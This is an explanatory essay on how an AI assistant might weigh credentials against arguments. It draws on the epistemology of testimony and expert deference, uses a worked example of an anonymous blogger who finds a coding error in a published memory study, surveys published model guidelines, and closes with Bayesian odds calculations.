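# How an AI assistant should weigh credentials against arguments

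## What it means for credentials and arguments to disagree

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions largely by drawing on what people have written. Those people disagree, and they differ in standing. Some hold a university post or speak for a government agency, while others write under a pseudonym on their own website. Often the people with standing also have the better reasons. When they do not, or do not seem to, an assistant that aims at true beliefs has to decide how much weight to give to who is speaking and how much to what the speaker has shown. People face the same problem, which the epistemologist Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

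Suppose a user asks whether a memory-training course works. Four psychologists with university posts published a study in a respected journal, in which they found that people who took the course remembered more than people who did not. The assistant also finds a blog post by someone who gives no name, degree or employer. The blogger downloaded the psychologists' data and code, and says that one line of the code swaps the labels of the two groups, so the people who took the course actually remembered less. The post includes the line, so anyone who can read code can examine it.

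Published analyses sometimes contain bugs. Retraction Watch's *I was shocked. I felt physically ill* (2020) describes how a researcher named Strand tried to replicate and extend her own published finding under very similar conditions and saw the share of participants showing the effect fall from 100% to 0%. The cause was a programming bug, and correcting it nullified the original result. Strand found the bug herself, so readers did not have to weigh a journal against an outside critic. But an error in an analysis does not always change the result. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that a research team told *Science* about a discrepancy between its manuscript and its published analysis pipeline. The team's reanalysis reportedly agreed with the original in direction, statistical significance and size, though *Science* was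 still evaluating it. So the blogger has to show both that the line is wrong and that the result depends on it.

### Testimony, credentials and arguments

Testimony is anything a person or organization asserts, taken as a reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out a narrower definition by C. A. J. Coady, which requires the speaker to have the relevant competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. Under Coady's definition, nobody could say whether the blogger had testified without first knowing whether the blogger was competent, which is what the assistant wants to find out. The broad definition counts the blogger's claim as testimony either way.

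A credential is a publicly recognised mark of standing, such as a degree, a post, an affiliation, or the name of a journal or agency. Goldman treats credentials as certification by other experts. Established authorities certify a trainee who has mastered the methods they think fundamental and who knows, or at least believes, what they take to be the basic facts of the field. A credential is therefore second-hand evidence, about as reliable as the certifiers' judgment, but it can be strong evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a local man who knows a little about plants with a woman who has a PhD in plant biology and studies poison oak. If each identifies a plant as poison oak, both can pass on knowledge, but a belief based on her word seems better supported.

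Thomas Grundmann points out in *Experts* that a reputation for expertise is neither necessary for being an expert (there are unrecognised geniuses) nor sufficient (there are charlatans). An independent claimant is someone who makes a claim in a field without having a recognised position in it. The label depends on the field, so a physics professor who writes about nutrition is an independent claimant there.

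Institutions, meaning organisations that make claims in their own name, need separate treatment because they can assert things that none of their members believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the UN Population Commission, whose 47 members divided the work on a 2002 report covering a dozen social and economic indicators. Before the report came out, no member had the evidence for its claim comparing population trends in North, Central and South America, and none believed it. Anyone who accepts such a claim is relying on the commission's procedure for combining its members' work, and the members' degrees are a poor guide to how well that procedure works.

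Argument quality is how strongly the stated evidence and reasoning support the conclusion, whoever states them. The blogger's post would be exactly as good an argument if one of the four psychologists read it aloud at a conference. A conclusion can be false despite a strong argument or true despite a weak one. The mathematician Ramanujan, one of Grundmann's examples, grasped the correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. A reader given only his formulas would have had almost no argument to assess, even though the formulas were right.

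### Hume, Reid and trust by default

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs some independent reason to trust a speaker or may trust until something goes wrong. Both sides mostly agree that people learn a great deal from testimony, and Gelfert (2018) writes in *Testimony* that they argue about the "how" and the "when". Hume, in *Of Miracles*, held that trust in witnesses comes only from having observed that people usually tell the truth and that the facts usually match their reports, so trust should rise and fall with experience. He would lower it when witnesses are few or of doubtful character, when they have an interest in what they affirm, and when they speak too hesitantly or too violently. He also considered the content of the report, citing a Roman saying to the effect that some stories would be incredible even from Cato, who was famous for his integrity.

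Reid, in *The Philosophy of Reid*, argued for the reverse order. He thought nature gives people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. If trust came from reasoning and experience, he argued, it should grow as children do, but it is strongest in childhood and experience reduces it. He added that if people believed nothing until they had examined it, most of them would find reasons to accept barely a thousandth of what they hear.

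The modern successors to the two positions are called reductionists and non-reductionists. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer has a right to believe the speaker unless the hearer has an undefeated reason for doubt. Reductionists have trouble explaining why a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. A difficult case for non-reductionists is someone reading a random blog. The reader has no reason to doubt the blogger, but simply believing what the blog says seems gullible.

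This dispute matters less when sources conflict. Goldman observes that default trust does not help when two speakers contradict each other, since a hearer cannot be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. The hearer has to rely on what they learn about each speaker. It makes a large difference whether a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child, or whether a man describing passing cars is wearing a blindfold. Reid would not object, since he allowed that the character, number and disinterestedness of witnesses can give testimony far more authority than it has on its own. Followers of Hume and Reid would therefore have the assistant look for much the same evidence about the psychologists and the blogger. They would disagree about whether to trust a single uncontradicted source about which the assistant knows nothing.

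### Four combinations, of which two are hard

A source may have a strong or a weak credential and may offer a strong or a weak argument.

| | Strong argument | Weak argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong credential** | A journal article with public data and code that reproduce the stated result | A health agency's one-line statement, with no reasons |
| **Weak credential** | An anonymous blogger who quotes the faulty line of code | An anonymous post that calls a study fraudulent and gives no grounds |

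The article with working code is easy to handle because the assistant has two reasons to believe it and none to doubt it. The unsupported accusation of fraud is also easy because, although it might be true, it should barely change what the assistant believes. The agency's bare statement and the blogger's detailed post are hard because each has only one of the two signs of truth, credentials or an argument, and either sign can mislead in ways that aren't obvious.

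The agency's stated argument is weak, but its staff may have a stronger one that the public statement leaves out. Goldman notes that experts often defend a view in detail only at a professional conference or in a specialist journal, so outsiders hear a truncated version through the popular press. A thin public statement may summarize a detailed argument, or there may be no such argument. With the blogger, the risk is the opposite, because an argument can look complete to a reader who does not know what would defeat it. A later line of the code may swap the labels back, in which case the blogger is right about the line but wrong about the study, and a reader could not tell from the post.

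Goldman himself is concerned with a related question, the novice/expert problem, which is how someone who cannot judge a subject can tell which of two claimed experts to believe. In the blogger's case only one side has a credential, so the rule "believe the credentialed side" gives an answer, though it may be the wrong one. Philosophers disagree even about whether an authority's word should replace a hearer's own reasons or be added to them. The hearer in the blogger's case is an AI assistant, which, unlike Goldman's novice, may be able to judge part of the subject.

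### How an assistant meets its sources

Some of an assistant's information comes from training, which adjusts a language model's internal weights to predict very large amounts of text. The model often retains a claim but not its source. The assistant may be able to state the finding about memory training but be unable to identify the study, or to tell whether forty web pages that repeat the finding all copied one press release.

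Search results usually come with a name and a web address, but their reliability varies widely. *ConflictScore* (2026), which introduces a measure of how models handle contradictory documents, describes retrieved evidence as ranging from authoritative references to conspiracy websites, although the measure itself treats every document alike. In a small preliminary test, the researchers had a model assess the trustworthiness of the documents before it rewrote its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, barely changed, going from 85.03 to 85.19. Research on "knowledge conflicts", which are clashes between sources or between a source and what a model learned in training, has been slow to consider the credibility of the sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) is, as far as its authors know, the first work in this area to do so.

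Users also paste in documents, which the assistant sees only as text, and a letterhead is easy to type. An excerpt may also omit a paragraph that qualified it. Sometimes the pasted material is itself a disagreement. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models read a group conversation whose participants gave conflicting numerical estimates, and had to produce a single figure.

Finally, some credentials come from users' own testimony. When someone writes "I'm a cardiologist," the assistant must decide whether to believe the claim before using it to judge anything else. Hume and Reid's disagreement about testimony is relevant here because the assistant often has no evidence for or against the claim.

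### How an assistant differs from a layperson

Goldman's novice either has no opinions in the field or lacks the confidence to use them. An assistant seldom fits that description. It has read the textbooks and much of the debate in the journals, so it comes close to what Goldman calls an expert in the weak sense, someone who knows the existing evidence and prominent researchers' views of it but may not have the right answer to the main question.

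Grundmann gives a reason not to be too impressed by this. He imagines Jane, who believes whatever she reads in a reliable textbook but cannot reach a single true belief in the subject by her own reasoning. He also imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get an instant answer to any question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max can produce any number of true mathematical beliefs, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann prefers to define an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons from it more reliably, and is competent enough as a result. An assistant that can only repeat what it has read is in Jane's position. But one that can trace the suspect variable through the rest of the psychologists' code and rerun the analysis with the line corrected is doing something Jane cannot. A layperson who does not program would have to take somebody's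 word for each of those steps.

How far this goes depends on the field. An assistant may be excellent at checking code and poor at judging whether a historian has read a damaged manuscript correctly, but it will write equally fluently about both, so its fluency is no guide to its competence. Where it has read little, it can also reason well and still wrongly reject a claim because it has met nothing like it. Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, since he had experienced nothing similar, but the prince was wrong.

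An assistant is usually less able than a person to verify who is speaking. Goldman's juror can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was at the scene and how well each can see. A patient can visit the clinic. An assistant with a search tool can confirm that a cardiologist with a certain name exists, but seldom that she is the person typing. Models' ability to notice marks of reliability doesn't help much either. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to conflicting evidence, warns against treating sensitivity to such cues as a measure of factual correctness. An assistant therefore has some reason to rely more on arguments, and less on claimed identities, than a layperson should in fields where it can check arguments well. In other fields, it has little to weigh against a credential it can confirm.

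### Believing and saying

Here, an assistant's belief in a claim means how probable it treats the claim as being when it answers, plans or acts. We can ask whether that probability is well founded without deciding whether the assistant has a mind. What the assistant should say also depends on the user, even when its confidence is the same. Suppose it has run the corrected code and now thinks the blogger is probably right. It might point a psychologist to the faulty line. It might tell a parent who is wondering whether to pay for the course that a published study found a benefit, but that someone has found what looks like a serious error in it, so it would be better not to pay for now.

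If the study were by cardiologists about a heart drug, rather than by psychologists about memory training, a false alarm could lead a patient to stop taking the drug. That risk is a good reason for the assistant to word its answer carefully and to send the patient to a doctor before changing their treatment. But it isn't evidence that the cardiologists wrote their code correctly, so it shouldn't lower the assistant's estimate that the blogger is right.

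## Whether to defer, judge for oneself or combine the two

Suppose the assistant has followed all of the psychologists' code and now thinks that the blogger is right and that the four psychologists, who study memory for a living, are wrong. It could give up its opinion and accept theirs, or keep its own and ignore their credentials. It could also treat the fact that they published the result as one piece of evidence and weigh it with the rest. Philosophers have defended each of these policies for people, usually with patients, jurors or voters in mind.

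### The case for deference

Linda Zagzebski defends an especially strict form of deference called preemption. She took the idea from Joseph Raz, who had developed it to explain political authority. Jennifer Lackey sets out Zagzebski's view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before rejecting it. On this view, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces the person's other reasons on the matter. The person still has those other reasons but does not weigh them against the authority's belief. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. A driver who accepts the law's authority may be in a hurry and may also dread a fine, but weighs neither in deciding to stop. An assistant that treated the psychologists this way would still know about the faulty line of code but wouldn't use that knowledge in deciding whether the course works.

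Zagzebski holds that people need a justification for taking someone as an authority. One justification is that they judge, using their faculties as well as they can to get at the truth, that they are more likely to reach a true belief by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out themselves. Another is that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive their own careful reflection.

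The main argument for preemption, from Raz, is about accuracy. He imagines someone who knows that, over some range of questions, they are wrong more often than the authority. They make up their own mind first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight when it differs from theirs. Whenever that weight isn't enough to change their mind, they follow the less reliable judge. Raz concludes that they can match the authority's accuracy only by letting its judgment replace theirs.

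Suppose an assistant and an authority answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The authority gets 900 right and the assistant 700, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 660 questions, and both will be right on 630 of those. On the other 340, the authority is right on 270 and the assistant on 70. If the assistant always defers, it gets 900 right. If it sticks to its own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements, it gets 850.

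Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predicted whether a light would flash red or green. When green came up 75% of the time, people guessed green about 75% of the time, whereas rats always guessed green and so were right 75% of the time. Someone who guesses green 75% of the time without knowing which flash is coming will be right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey grants that the argument is intuitive. She imagines being bad at recognising sexist remarks and having a colleague who is good at it. If she weighed the colleague's opinion against her own, she might side with her own unreliable beliefs, and the sexism that makes them unreliable might also distort the weighing. Paulina Sliwa similarly thinks moral advice is useful because it ends deliberation that might otherwise turn into rationalising. An assistant could have the same problem. If training had left it too easily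 impressed by posts that claim to expose a mistake, it would probably also give too little weight to the people accused of making it.

### Can someone who defers notice a bad authority?

Lackey's main objection concerns authorities who say something plainly false. In her example, a churchgoer regards a pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything else the churchgoer knows about men and women, it is rational for the churchgoer to believe him.

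Zagzebski replies that an outrageous statement can defeat the belief that the speaker is an authority. Her example is a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient is more confident that nobody should take so many pills than that this physician is a good guide to health, and so stops treating the physician as an authority. Preemption was meant to apply only while the patient trusted the physician.

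Lackey objects that this reply still makes it rational for the churchgoer to accept the pastor's claim for as long as the trust lasts, and in closed communities it can survive almost anything. Someone who grew up among white supremacists will use the group's beliefs to judge whether its teachings stand up to reflection, and will tend to find that they do. Lackey also objects that the reply doesn't explain how a claim could ever strike the believer as outrageous. A claim sounds outrageous only in light of other things one knows. The believer was supposed to have set those aside, and comparing the claim with them, Lackey says, "just sounds like weighing."

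A defender of preemption could answer that the patient uses background knowledge to decide whether the physician is still an authority, but not to decide how many pills to take. That seems coherent, and it would deal with the case of the 4,000 pills. But the patient then has to keep comparing what the physician says with what the patient already knows. This patient differs from one who weighs evidence only in how far the physician can stray before the patient stops listening. Lackey similarly thinks that someone who weighs evidence could accept the rule "follow an authority, except when you have strong evidence that it is no longer one on this matter".

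Preemption helps even less when two authorities disagree. Two national health agencies may recommend different doses of the same vitamin. If the assistant let both recommendations replace its other reasons, it would believe a contradiction. If it prefers the agency with better support, it is weighing evidence rather than simply deferring.

Lackey also attacks Raz's argument directly. She points out that someone could follow an authority every time without preemption, by giving its word more weight than all their other reasons combined, and be just as accurate. She then argues that always following the authority is less accurate than following it except when one knows it is wrong, is certain that it is, or finds what it says highly doubtful.

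Whether she is right about the exceptions depends on how well the person picks them. Suppose that in 50 of the 340 disagreements the assistant has found an error it can reproduce, such as a mislabeled variable, and that it is right in 45 of those 50. If it trusts itself in those cases and defers in all others, it gets 940 answers right, more than the authority does. On a yes-or-no question, making an exception improves its accuracy whenever it is right more than half the time in cases of that kind. But it is right in only about a fifth of disagreements overall, so it needs some sign that identifies the cases where it does better. Finding its own argument convincing is not enough, since it may have found its argument equally convincing in many of the 270 cases where it was wrong.

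Lackey's examples of exceptions differ a good deal in how much they help. An exception for cases where one knows the authority is wrong is certain to help, because nobody can know something false. But it is no use as a guide, since people who are wrong often think they know. An exception for cases where one feels certain helps only if one's certainty is usually correct. Raz's conclusion is hard to resist if, as he assumed, no other relevant information is available. The reproducible error in the psychologists' code is the sort of information that his assumption excludes.

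Lackey's last worry about preemption is that it leaves people with very little to fall back on if they come to reject the authority they trusted. Someone who has spent years believing whatever an authority said has had no reason to look for opposing evidence, or to think about the evidence they came across.

Lackey thinks people should always treat experts as advisers rather than authorities, as jurors do when they hear experts from both sides and reach a verdict on all the evidence. An adviser is expected to give reasons, answer questions and help the listener understand, so the listener has more to go on than a bare conclusion. Even when Lackey cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable, she thinks she can tell which is clearer and more open-minded. That is true, but it is unclear how much this helps, because a patient, clear adviser can be wrong, and people who want to mislead have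 every reason to be patient and clear.

### Huemer and Levy on relying on experts

Michael Huemer defends deference without preemption. In "Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?" (2005), he compares accepting the experts' conclusion on a controversial issue, evaluating the evidence and arguments for oneself, and giving up on finding the answer. He argues that someone who wants to hold true beliefs and avoid false ones usually does better by accepting the experts' conclusion or giving up than by evaluating the arguments, which is what teachers of critical thinking recommend.

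Laypeople may gain little from judging a question for themselves. If the experts agree, a layperson who already accepts their view will either keep the same belief after studying the arguments or reach a different conclusion that is probably mistaken. If the experts are still divided after decades of work, a few evenings of reading are unlikely to settle the matter, and having no opinion would be more sensible.

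One objection is that people need critical thinking to identify experts. A supporter of Huemer can reply that identifying experts is much easier than doing their work. Most people could find a competent structural engineer, though they could not calculate whether a bridge will stand. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that laypeople have to rely on experts but doubts that they can choose well between experts who disagree.

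Levy starts from how little most people can answer for themselves, giving the examples of whether to get a booster vaccine and whether to buy a beachfront house despite predictions of sea-level rise. To settle such questions directly, a layperson would need much of the experts' training. Goldman therefore suggested judging the experts instead of the issue, by looking at how they perform in argument, how many other experts agree with them, what those who assess experts think of them, what interests and biases they have, and what their track records are. Levy accepts that people use criteria like these and often gain knowledge by doing so, but he denies that the criteria are enough for someone who doesn't already trust the right sources.

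Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts in argument every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. A layperson who watches a climate scientist lose to an industry spokesman therefore learns only who is better at debating. Agreement among experts is also hard for a layperson to assess. People who reject a consensus usually know that it exists but attribute it to groupthink or political pressure. To answer them, one has to know whether the experts depend on one another too much. Scientists routinely depend on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and may drop a line of research because her colleagues have. How much of this is healthy differs between fields such as computational linguistics and glaciology, and Levy thinks it takes expertise in the field to tell. Citation counts raise the same difficulty, since critics may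 go uncited because their work is poor or because insiders ignore them.

In Levy's view, people use the criteria to extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. Those who begin with good sources tend to do well, while those who begin with bad ones can do badly even if they apply the criteria just as carefully. He compares a layperson who tries to judge between experts to a scientist who speaks confidently about someone else's field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. In both cases, he thinks, the trespass is itself a reason to doubt the judgment. He thinks philosophers should stop looking for a solution to the novice/expert problem and work on getting people to trust better sources in the first place.

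This leaves people who trust the wrong sources unable to correct the mistake on their own. Levy admits that the criteria are almost always unhelpful to people who are at a loss or on the wrong side of an issue. That may be too pessimistic about people who can check something concrete, like a line of code. But it fits an AI assistant in one respect, because the assistant did not choose its initial trust in sources, which comes largely from its training. If Levy is right, a developer that trained its model to trust poor sources can't expect the model to correct this just by reasoning carefully.

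Deference also depends on the expert's sincerity, which arguments about accuracy tend to leave out. Elizabeth Fricker holds that accepting a better-informed person's judgment over one's own is "rationally mandatory", provided one has good ground to trust that person's sincerity. Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks this ground is often missing. A doctor may want a patient to believe that a bad outcome was just bad luck, and a scientist may want a grant. These experts are not necessarily lying, but the listener has some reason for doubt and is badly placed to resolve it. Guerrero notes that expertise makes testimony better because the expert is more likely to know the answer, but also worse because the listener is less able to check it. The four psychologists have a similar interest in protecting their published finding. Raz's arithmetic accounts for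 this problem only if the authority's 900 correct answers are what it says in public rather than what it privately believes.

### The case for judging for oneself

The opposite policy is to believe whatever one's own examination of the evidence supports, no matter who disagrees. It has a long history. John Locke wrote that taking on other people's opinions does not make us more knowledgeable, even if they happen to be true. Immanuel Kant held that enlightenment required the courage to use one's own understanding.

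Judging for oneself is appealing partly because understanding is worth more than a correct answer. A parent who has only heard that a memory course works can't say how large the benefit was or whether it would apply to an eight-year-old, and won't know what to make of a later study that finds no benefit. People are also responsible for the beliefs they live by, and never having thought about a question seems a poor excuse for a serious mistake.

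John Hardwig, whom Lackey quotes, answers that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. A layperson who overrules an expert they know to be better placed isn't more rational for having done the work personally. Deciding carefully whom to trust also seems to count as using one's own understanding. The argument from autonomy therefore gives people a good reason to want explanations, but less reason to prefer their own conclusions.

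A second argument is that institutions make mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne, but later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. Anyone who simply deferred was wrong for as long as the organisation was. Deference also does harm that no one person's accuracy reflects, because if everybody deferred, nobody would look for errors. Strand found the programming bug behind her own published result only after she tried to replicate it.

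But someone can look for an error without believing that there is one. A researcher can spend a year testing the idea that a standard drug doesn't work while thinking that it probably does. So a community's need for people who check things gives them a reason to check, but not a reason to believe their own conclusions over everyone else's. A list of institutional mistakes also doesn't show that independent judgment does better. People tend to remember the lone critic who was vindicated and forget the others, and a comparison would require knowing how often the institution was right and how often the people who rejected its view were wrong.

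The more serious objection is that novices misjudge arguments, and not only because good debaters can mislead them. Levy cites work by Stephen John, who argues that many laypeople misunderstand how science works. They expect scientists to rely on one another rarely or never, so they can mistake routine, justified practice for fraud or corruption. Someone with that expectation might read leaked emails in which climate scientists defer to a colleague's data, and find the case for a conspiracy strong. They might reason well from the emails, but they are relying on a false assumption without knowing it, and thinking harder about the emails would not reveal it.

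Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, because one can build on whatever the two sides agree about. The psychologists and the blogger agree about who took part, what they scored and which software analysed the scores. They disagree only about one line and its effects, so a reader who could not have designed the study might still be able to settle the dispute. A dispute about whether the scores measured memory at all may leave the reader much less agreement to build on.

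### The case for combining the two

A third policy is to use all the evidence one has when judging how probable a claim is. Rudolf Carnap called this the principle of total evidence. The psychologists' publication is evidence because people with their training usually get their analyses right, but pure independence ignores it. Pure deference ignores the line of code, which is also evidence. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who reasons by the rules of probability can never expect to make a worse choice by first looking at evidence that takes no money, time or effort to examine.

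Raz's compromiser, who weighs the authority's opinion, does worse by using the wrong weight, so the example does not refute this view. Someone who knew that the authority was right 90% of the time and that they themselves were right 70% of the time, and who had nothing else to go on, would side with the authority in all 340 disagreements. They would give the same 1,000 answers as someone who practised preemption.

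Someone who combines the evidence would also know which answers to be surer of. A person who practises preemption has no reason to be surer of one answer than another, and so is 90% confident in all of them. The person who combines the evidence can see that when the two judges agree, the shared answer is right about 95% of the time, and that when they disagree, the authority is right only about 79% of the time. This difference can affect what people do, since a one-in-five chance that a surgeon is wrong may be a good reason to get another opinion when a one-in-twenty chance would not be.

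Critics can fairly say that the principle of total evidence is hard to apply. A reader who has no figures like 90 and 70 must estimate how reliable the psychologists are, how reliable the reader's own judgment of code is, and whether the two are likely to go wrong for the same reason. Each estimate leaves room for wishful thinking. A reader who dislikes memory courses can decide that journals publish a lot of bad work, then cite peer review the next week when a journal confirms something they like. Preemption makes this kind of evasion easier to spot, because a person who wants to escape an authority's verdict has to deny that it is an authority, which others can notice and challenge. A person who weighs the evidence can escape the verdict through a few small adjustments that others, and even the person making them, may not notice.

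This is a real weakness, and it is the best reason to be wary of any assistant that explains at length why an official body is mistaken. But deference has the same weakness. People can choose authorities to suit the conclusion they want, just as they can adjust their weights, and Lackey's closed communities choose all their authorities this way. Readers can limit the damage by deciding how much a peer-reviewed study should count before they learn what it concluded, and keeping to that decision when they dislike the answer. They can also require something they could show to a sceptic, such as code that anyone can run, before they overrule a source that is usually right.

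### How the arguments apply to an assistant

Raz's argument depends on comparing two judges over a range of questions. For a person, the range is usually a subject such as medicine or law, but for an assistant it often has to be narrower. Assessing one psychology paper, for example, can involve both tracing a variable through a program and deciding whether a word-list test is a good measure of memory. An assistant may be better than most psychologists at the first task and much worse at the second. It would then make sense for it to trust its own reading of the code and take the psychologists' word about the test.

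To do this, an assistant has to know where its own judgment is good. People learn this slowly, often from embarrassing mistakes. A developer can find out faster by giving a model thousands of questions with known answers in each field and comparing its results with those of experts. Without such a comparison, it is safer to assume that the assistant is a novice, however well it writes about the subject. Levy's warning about trespassing seems especially relevant here. When a physicist makes claims about nutrition, the change of field is easy to notice, and colleagues may point it out. It is easier to miss when an assistant moves from one field to another in the middle of a paragraph.

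Lackey's point about closed communities also applies to AI assistants. Suppose a developer has trained a model to treat an agency as the final authority on a subject. If the model then reflects on the agency's statements and finds them convincing, this is weak evidence that they are true, because the same training shaped both its trust and its reflection. Training a model to distrust agencies would create the same problem in reverse. Her worry about having nothing to fall back on when a trusted authority fails is less pressing, because an assistant that defers has usually read the dissenters too. The worry would apply if a developer had removed the dissenters' work from the training data.

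The argument from autonomy changes most when applied to an assistant. Even if thinking for oneself has value, it is hard to see what an assistant loses by taking an expert's word. The user may lose something if the assistant passes on a conclusion without the reasons. A person who defers to a mistaken agency or falls for a clever blog post misleads a few friends, but an assistant that makes the same mistake may repeat it to everyone who asks. That makes errors worse whether the assistant defers, judges for itself or combines the two, and it is a reason to give users enough of the evidence for some of them to notice mistakes.

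On balance, combining the two seems best, with a strong presumption in favour of the better-qualified source unless the assistant can show that its own judgment is reliable. In many fields this would look almost exactly like deference. It would differ when the assistant could point to something checkable, and in how much confidence the assistant reported.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles for their models that bear on this question. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true.

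This rules out preemption by official bodies but still allows Claude to treat their positions as evidence. That evidence is often very good, and a model that disagreed with health agencies whenever it found a clever argument would be badly calibrated. Anthropic's instruction is therefore close to the principle of total evidence, and like that principle, it doesn't specify how much an official position should count.

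OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) put more emphasis on sources. OpenAI told its models to focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources when answering factual questions, and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, it told them to give the strongest arguments for each position and to divide attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support." Acceptance and support go together for most topics, but in the dispute over the memory course they favour different sides, because psychologists may well accept the published result while the working code supports the blogger. OpenAI did not say which should count for more.

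Other parts of the same document would have prevented a model from simply siding with the journal and leaving the blogger out. OpenAI counted deliberately withholding information as a kind of lying if the information would materially change what the user understands to be true. It also objected to steering users towards an agenda, including through selective emphasis or the omission of viewpoints, because it considered forming opinions a core part of human autonomy. This is the argument from autonomy again, applied to the user's thinking instead of the model's.

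OpenAI's instruction to take an objective point of view was a default that developers and users could change. In OpenAI's example, a developer has the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model can therefore change how the product treats disputed topics, much as a government can limit its chatbot to official sources. OpenAI made an exception for settings where people expect objectivity, ChatGPT in particular. There, a third party's customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

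OpenAI has since made two relevant revisions to the document. The first, on August 18, 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On October 29, the company reorganised the whole document. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explained that more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

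In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and so substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The warning concerns what people want and what society should choose, so it doesn't require a model to defer on whether a published result is correct. A model can tell a parent that the published result is probably wrong and still leave the parent to decide whether to buy the course.

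Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several principles support the same answer, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. An easy example of a conflict between credentials and arguments would be an anonymous post that says the earth is flat. A model could get that right by trusting scientists, examining the evidence or doing both, and its developer wouldn't learn which it had done.

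## Combining the two in one calculation

To weigh a credential together with an argument, an assistant has to express both in the same terms. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, makes this possible because it gives the amount by which any piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. The rule is simplest with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. In this form, the rule is:

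posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. With H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of the claim given the evidence, the same rule reads:

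P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The credential affects the prior odds, which come from the base rate, or how often a given kind of claim from a given kind of source turns out to be true. The argument affects the likelihood ratio. The assistant learns directly only that an argument passed the assistant's check, not that it is sound, and arguments for false claims sometimes pass too. The likelihood ratio is therefore the pass rate for true claims divided by the pass rate for false claims, which is the check's false-acceptance rate.

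### The odds on the blogger's claim

The blogger claims that a swapped label reversed the result of the memory study. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of such claims by anonymous bloggers are right. A real figure would have to come from records of how such claims turned out. The 20% already accounts for the psychologists' credentials. Perhaps only 2% of analyses by trained psychologists contain a bug that reverses the result, and a post like the blogger's raises the probability to 20%. An assistant that started from 20% and then lowered it because the study appeared in a good journal would be counting the journal twice.

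Suppose the assistant reads the line of code, follows the blogger's explanation and finds it convincing. Reading this way, it might find 90% of right claims convincing but also 30% of wrong ones, because it would miss a later line that swaps the labels back. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the odds that the claim is right rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such claims, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The assistant finds 180 of the right ones and 240 of the wrong ones convincing, so 180 of those 420 are right.

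Suppose the assistant reruns the whole analysis with the line corrected, and the result reverses. This check might also pass 90% of right claims but only 2% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 45, so the odds become 45 to 4, a probability of 92%. Of the same 1,000 claims, 180 right ones and 16 wrong ones pass. The blogger and the post are the same in both cases, but a false claim is much less likely to pass the rerun. If the assistant said only "I checked the argument and it holds up", the user couldn't tell whether the claim had a 43% or a 92% chance of being right.

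The claim becomes more likely true than false when:

pass rate for true claims / false-acceptance rate > prior odds against the claim

The odds against the blogger are 4 to 1, so the check has to pass right claims more than 4 times as often as wrong ones. If it passes 90% of right claims, it must pass fewer than 22.5% of wrong ones. For a source whose claims are right only 1% of the time, the odds against are 99 to 1, and the same check must pass fewer than about 0.9% of wrong claims. Finding an argument convincing is very unlikely to be that good a test.

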